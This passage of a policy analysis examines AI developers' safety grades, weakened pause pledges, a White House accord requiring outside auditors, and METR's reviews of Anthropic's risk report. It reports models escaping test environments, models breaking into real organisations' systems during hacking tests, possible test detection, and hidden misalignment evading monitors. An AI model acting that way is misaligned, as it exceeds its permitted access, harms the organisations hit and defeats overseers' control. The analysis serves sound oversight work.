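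Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did, but now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on what they do. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its safety requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backtracked. The companies that gave a reason cited competition, arguing that a developer should not have to apply strict rules that its rivals ignore.

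The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel feared a race to the bottom in which each company cites the others, and it wants developers to promise to pause regardless of what their rivals do.

Developers have some good reason to make their promises depend on what rivals do. If one careful company stops and the rest continue, it loses its influence and the danger may remain. In theory, a conditional promise can also hold where an unconditional one would be abandoned. But it restrains a company only if others can tell when the conditions apply. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on terms that everyone could verify. Neither company defined what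 would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ in December to B- in July, even though it had retreated from an earlier promise, because reviewers found its framework the most detailed and credited its planned outside reviews. It might have scored higher still if it had kept the promise. But a customer who looked only at the grade would have thought that Anthropic's commitments had become stronger.

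### Changes that followed a rating

The clearest example of a developer doing what a rater asked is Anthropic's publication of its whistleblowing policy. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI was the only company to have published its full policy, and that OpenAI had done so only after journalists revealed that it restricted what staff could say about the company. The institute urged Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish theirs. By December Anthropic had promised to publish its policy, and by July 2026 it had done so. Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details, but xAI had not published a policy.

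One in four is a modest success rate, and the one success may be due less to the index than to California's law on leading developers, which protects whistleblowers and took effect in January 2026. A published policy may also do little for employees. Reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable on paper, but that Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company.

Wan and colleagues say that their index led some companies to disclose how they protect their model weights. Eight of the 13 companies they scored now do so. That is a better result than the White House study found, although the two studies covered different companies. Developers get credit on the index for describing their defences, however weak those defences are.

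Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its index was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. His evidence was that more than half of them now answer the survey, after showing little interest at first. But he has a stake in the index's success, and participation has stopped growing, with five of eight companies answering in December 2025 and five of nine in 2026.

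Developers have also abandoned practices that raters praised. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with the only trials with human participants on whether a model could help someone create a biological threat. A year later it found that no company had run such trials on the main model it assessed. Anthropic's grade for risk assessment fell from B in December 2025 to C+.

The effect of ratings is hard to separate from that of new laws. Five of the nine companies have published and updated safety frameworks, but they did so as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Google added harmful manipulation to the risks in its framework, and Wan and colleagues point out that this matches a risk named in the EU's code of practice for AI developers. Nearly every leading developer faces the same raters, journalists and laws, so there is no similar group of unrated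 companies to compare them with. Researchers could instead compare the practices that a rater asked each company to adopt with those it never mentioned, but with so few companies the results would be uncertain.

Ratings may have more influence by setting norms than by embarrassing individual companies, and they can set norms even if no customer reads the scores. The first Transparency Index, in 2023, contributed to the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and to a bill in the US Congress, according to Wan and colleagues. Some companies also set up internal procedures for answering its questions, although answering was voluntary.

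Five large developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, finished in the middle of the 2025 index. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, a rating could set a minimum standard, which raters could raise gradually. This explanation is only a guess based on five companies, and it doesn't fit xAI, which tied for last place on openness and got an F for safety seven months later.

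### Customers and the Pentagon

Business customers may already reward openness. The four companies in the Transparency Index that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, against 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. A company that builds a model into its own product takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask questions. But Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39, and another company refused to take part because it thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a business supplier. The index also gives many of its points for disclosures, such as those on data and energy use, that may have little to do with safety.

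Outsiders can't easily measure whether customers leave a developer after a bad grade. Wan and colleagues found that no company publishes detailed figures on how much people use its main model. Only three publish an organisation chart of the teams behind it, so outsiders would also struggle to see whether a bad reputation drives away safety staff. Share prices are of little help, because OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies when these grades came out and the value of Google or Meta depends heavily on advertising. Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers could measure how much market value it loses after an incident, as they did for companies caught falsifying their accounts.

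The best-documented customer reaction was to punish a developer for setting limits. In February 2026 Anthropic, concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

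The dispute weakens the case for relying on large buyers, since the US military was one of Tomei and colleagues' main examples of a customer whose requirements could make AI safer. A buyer's demands make a developer more careful only if the buyer wants more care. However, the Pentagon is part of the state, and a bank or hospital could not have imposed the same designation.

Anthropic's revenue kept growing fast, but nobody knows how much it would have earned without the dispute. The company's refusal did not fully satisfy the safety reviewers, who praised its limits on surveillance but criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike that hit a school in Iran. Its chief executive said he did not know how the military had used the model. Other developers have been more accommodating to military customers. xAI, which got an F, has committed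 to supplying them "without ideological constraints".

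## The first outside audits of AI developers

The groups that graded these companies mostly had to rely on what the companies chose to publish. An auditor with inside access can check that information. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI), promising President Trump that each company would bring in such an auditor. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, nor did any foreign developer.

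*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves, though the text leaves open the possibility that the promises might one day become law. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their models had got out of test environments, and the accord commits companies to preventing models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

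### Four layers and what they leave out

Under the accord, each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator should each check that these controls work. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

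The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the White House's AI task force on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The task force had formally adopted its charter in October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020, and each layer of the accord has a close counterpart in financial reporting.

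| Layer of the accord | Counterpart in financial reporting | Dates agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on models | Internal controls over financial reporting | Plan announced by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team that checks the controls | Internal auditors | Formed by 31 December |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Independent accounting firm | Hired by 31 December; no date for finishing the work |
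| Independent board committee | Audit committee | Companies "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January to review compliance |

The accord has no equivalent of accounting standards. The outside auditor is supposed to assess whether controls are "operating as intended" (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026), but each company decides what its controls are intended to do. A company that intended to test for chemical weapons risks only once a year could therefore pass a competent audit. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so a common standard may follow.

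Accountants may not audit their own advice, but the accord doesn't stop a firm from designing a developer's controls and then assessing them. No equivalent of the PCAOB inspects the auditors' work. The findings go to the board committee, with no duty to publish them. Customers, insurers and investors can't reward a developer for a good audit or punish it for a bad one if only the board reads the findings, so the lack of a duty to publish is the most important omission for anyone who wants reputation to substitute for regulation.

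A financial auditor gives an opinion on the accounts as well as the controls behind them. The accord doesn't require companies to produce anything like accounts, such as a statement of how much risk their models pose.

Oddly, the timetable requires companies to hire an auditor a month before they need to have minimum standards for it to check. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a limited audit takes weeks or months, so the board committees could meet in January without an auditor's report. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the auditor's job is to "monitor model safety", which is broader than the accord's wording. Anthropic and OpenAI may try to meet the deadline with outside evaluators they already have.

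### What outsiders may see and publish

Outside testing of models began before the accord. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Outside groups tested GPT-5 on hacking, deception, planning laboratory work, and working alone for long periods. Testers learn a lot about a model this way, but they find out little about the company that developed it.

In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran a one-month pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents working inside those companies might escape the companies' control. The companies could withhold information from the published report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but METR stated that, except where noted, nothing they withheld was important to its conclusions.

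In his September call for a slowdown, Amodei wanted every leading developer to give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models. Amodei considered this the key to verifying any agreement to slow down, and committed Anthropic to it whatever its rivals did.

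Anthropic announced the terms on 15 October. Six METR staff got company hardware, office space, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

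In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The table compares the October and November arrangements with a METR review of Anthropic that came out after the October announcement but followed older terms.

| | METR's October review of Anthropic | METR staff inside Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
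|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The internal version of one report | Nearly the same as Anthropic's risk team | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope |
| Developer's power to stop or delay publication | Could veto it | No veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Developer's power to redact | Any part | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |

It is unclear who pays for any of this work, apart from the hardware and office space that Anthropic provides. That is a serious gap because the source of payment seemed to matter a lot in Gujarat and in the audits of clothing and electronics suppliers.

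Delaying disclosure for a few weeks protects the public if an assessor has found a security hole and OpenAI needs time to repair it. But if the assessor has found that a new model is dangerous, the same delay could mean that customers adopt the model before they learn of the danger.

Redactions do less damage when readers know about them. When METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's work in November, it had the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. A developer could also show its auditor one document and the public another. METR (2026) dealt with this in March, when it reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models. It promised to update its review if changes in the next public version materially affected its opinions.

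Preparing material for outsiders can also expose mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering material for METR in August found transcripts that the search had missed, which revealed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

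This happened because someone at Anthropic had to assemble a complete set of files for an outsider, and it did not require METR to catch anyone. The case is also slight evidence against outside testing, because all four break-ins happened in tests that one outside partner had built, where a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

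Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is closer to a set of accounts than what the accord requires. It assesses the danger of catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend), the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July.

Anthropic argues in the report that its models are unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly, and that the forms of misalignment it knows about should do little damage. It considers severe hidden misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour very unlikely, and thinks the kind that appears only in certain situations should do little harm on average. If something does go wrong, it thinks safeguards such as monitoring will probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic is least confident in its safeguards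 against severe hidden misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour, and considers them only "somewhat likely" to work. It also lists reasons it might be wrong, including that models may detect tests more often than it believes. The report includes a review by Claude.

On 20 October, METR published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked solely from the internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". They did not have the access that Anthropic had announced five days earlier.

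Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

The reason for the low risk matters because the risk may not stay low. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has hidden harmful goals, a 1% chance that such a model is capable enough to attempt a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that safeguards fail to stop it. The overall risk is 0.05%. If the 1% rises to 50% for a more capable successor, the overall risk rises to 2.5%, even though training and safeguards are as good as before. An insurer that saw only the words "low risk" might offer the same price for both models.

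The doubt about Anthropic's methods also makes its reassuring reports less informative. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. If Anthropic's methods would indicate a low risk 90% of the time when the risk is low, and 70% of the time when it is high, a reassuring report should lower the investor's estimate only to 8%.

Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public still doesn't know what the examples were, but the reviewers' assessment is useful information that no outside rater could have supplied.

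On 5 November METR reviewed the part of the report about automated AI research, this time with access to a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In October METR had been reassured mainly by the models' limited capabilities, but it now doubted whether one important capability was as limited as Anthropic thought. Both reviews came out more than three months after 15 July, which is a long wait for customers.

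### How free METR was to criticise

METR's October review publicly criticised Anthropic in strong terms. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but redacted nothing. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR made minor changes to wording and method but did not change its conclusions.

This is encouraging, but the published reviews are not a fair sample of how developers treat criticism, because the public might never have heard of a review that a developer vetoed. METR also agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in both reviews, and Anthropic might react differently if METR concluded that the risk was high just before the release of an expensive model.

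The October terms rule out a veto in the embedded team's case, but METR still has reasons to be tactful, because it needs developers' cooperation to do its work and Anthropic could decline to renew the arrangement. METR's work at OpenAI makes it less dependent on Anthropic, but it could lose access to both companies if it gained a reputation for harshness.

### Disputes over independence and scope

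In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) complains that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may do them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls and limit the assessment to a few easy questions. Customers might then mistake the favourable report for approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their methods and commercial ties, and independent checks on their work.

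Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and could gain business from stricter requirements. Her criticism is still right, because the accord's wording would permit the arrangement she describes. But requirements based on accountancy might exclude evaluators like METR, which understand AI models better than most audit firms do. Desai acknowledges that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. She also worries that expensive assessments would shut out smaller developers.

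METR's independence is open to question. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The evidence of closeness is METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside.

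Specialists are so scarce that a rule that strict might leave few people able to do the job. The October review also shows that METR's social ties did not stop it from criticising Anthropic. Gyges was writing in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto over the embedded team's reports, but the point about authority still holds. Government examiners stay in a bank whether or not the bank likes their findings, and their agencies can order the bank to change. METR can only publish what it finds. If Anthropic expelled METR after a bad report, the public would probably notice, and the risk of that embarrassment is the arrangement's main protection.

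A developer that controls the scope of an audit can influence the result without editing the report. OpenAI's assessors each work within an agreed scope, so a serious problem could fall outside all four agreements. Some critics want evaluators to refuse any job in which the developer sets the limits and keeps them secret. Limits are unavoidable because a few people can't examine everything a large company does, but there is little excuse for hiding them. Jurkovic and colleagues stated theirs at the start of their review. A stronger safeguard would let assessors follow evidence beyond the agreed scope and report any refusal by the developer.

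Version 3.1 of Anthropic's safety policy required a full outside review in certain cases, such as when a report on a highly capable model was significantly redacted, but left Anthropic to judge whether a case qualified.

The accord's supporters and critics disagree about whether voluntary promises are enough. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to a run of alarming safety failures. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Anthropic has drafted its own bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought a leaked version was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

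### How much assurance these audits give

None of these arrangements has an official rating on Brundage and colleagues' four-level scale of how far an audit can be trusted, so the placements below are judgements based on the access each arrangement allows.

| Arrangement | Approximate level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review | Below AAL-1 | METR read one internal report and ran no tests for the review |
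| METR's November review | AAL-1, with some features of AAL-2 | Extensive internal data, but on only one kind of risk |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | AAL-2, if they use their access fully | Broad access to internal systems, but only six people |
| OpenAI's assessors | AAL-1 to AAL-2 | Depends on what each agreement covers |
| Auditors under the accord | Could be any level, or none | The accord sets no minimum for access or effort |

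The METR team inside Anthropic comes closest to AAL-3, the level meant to catch deliberate deception. But its six members could hardly examine everything AAL-3 requires, and someone other than Anthropic would have to pay them for the audit to reach that level.

Only two of the accord's six signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, appear to have standing arrangements that could reach AAL-2, the level Brundage and colleagues recommend for the most advanced developers. Google and Meta gained some experience of giving outsiders access through METR's pilot, but the accord would allow them to stay well below AAL-2.
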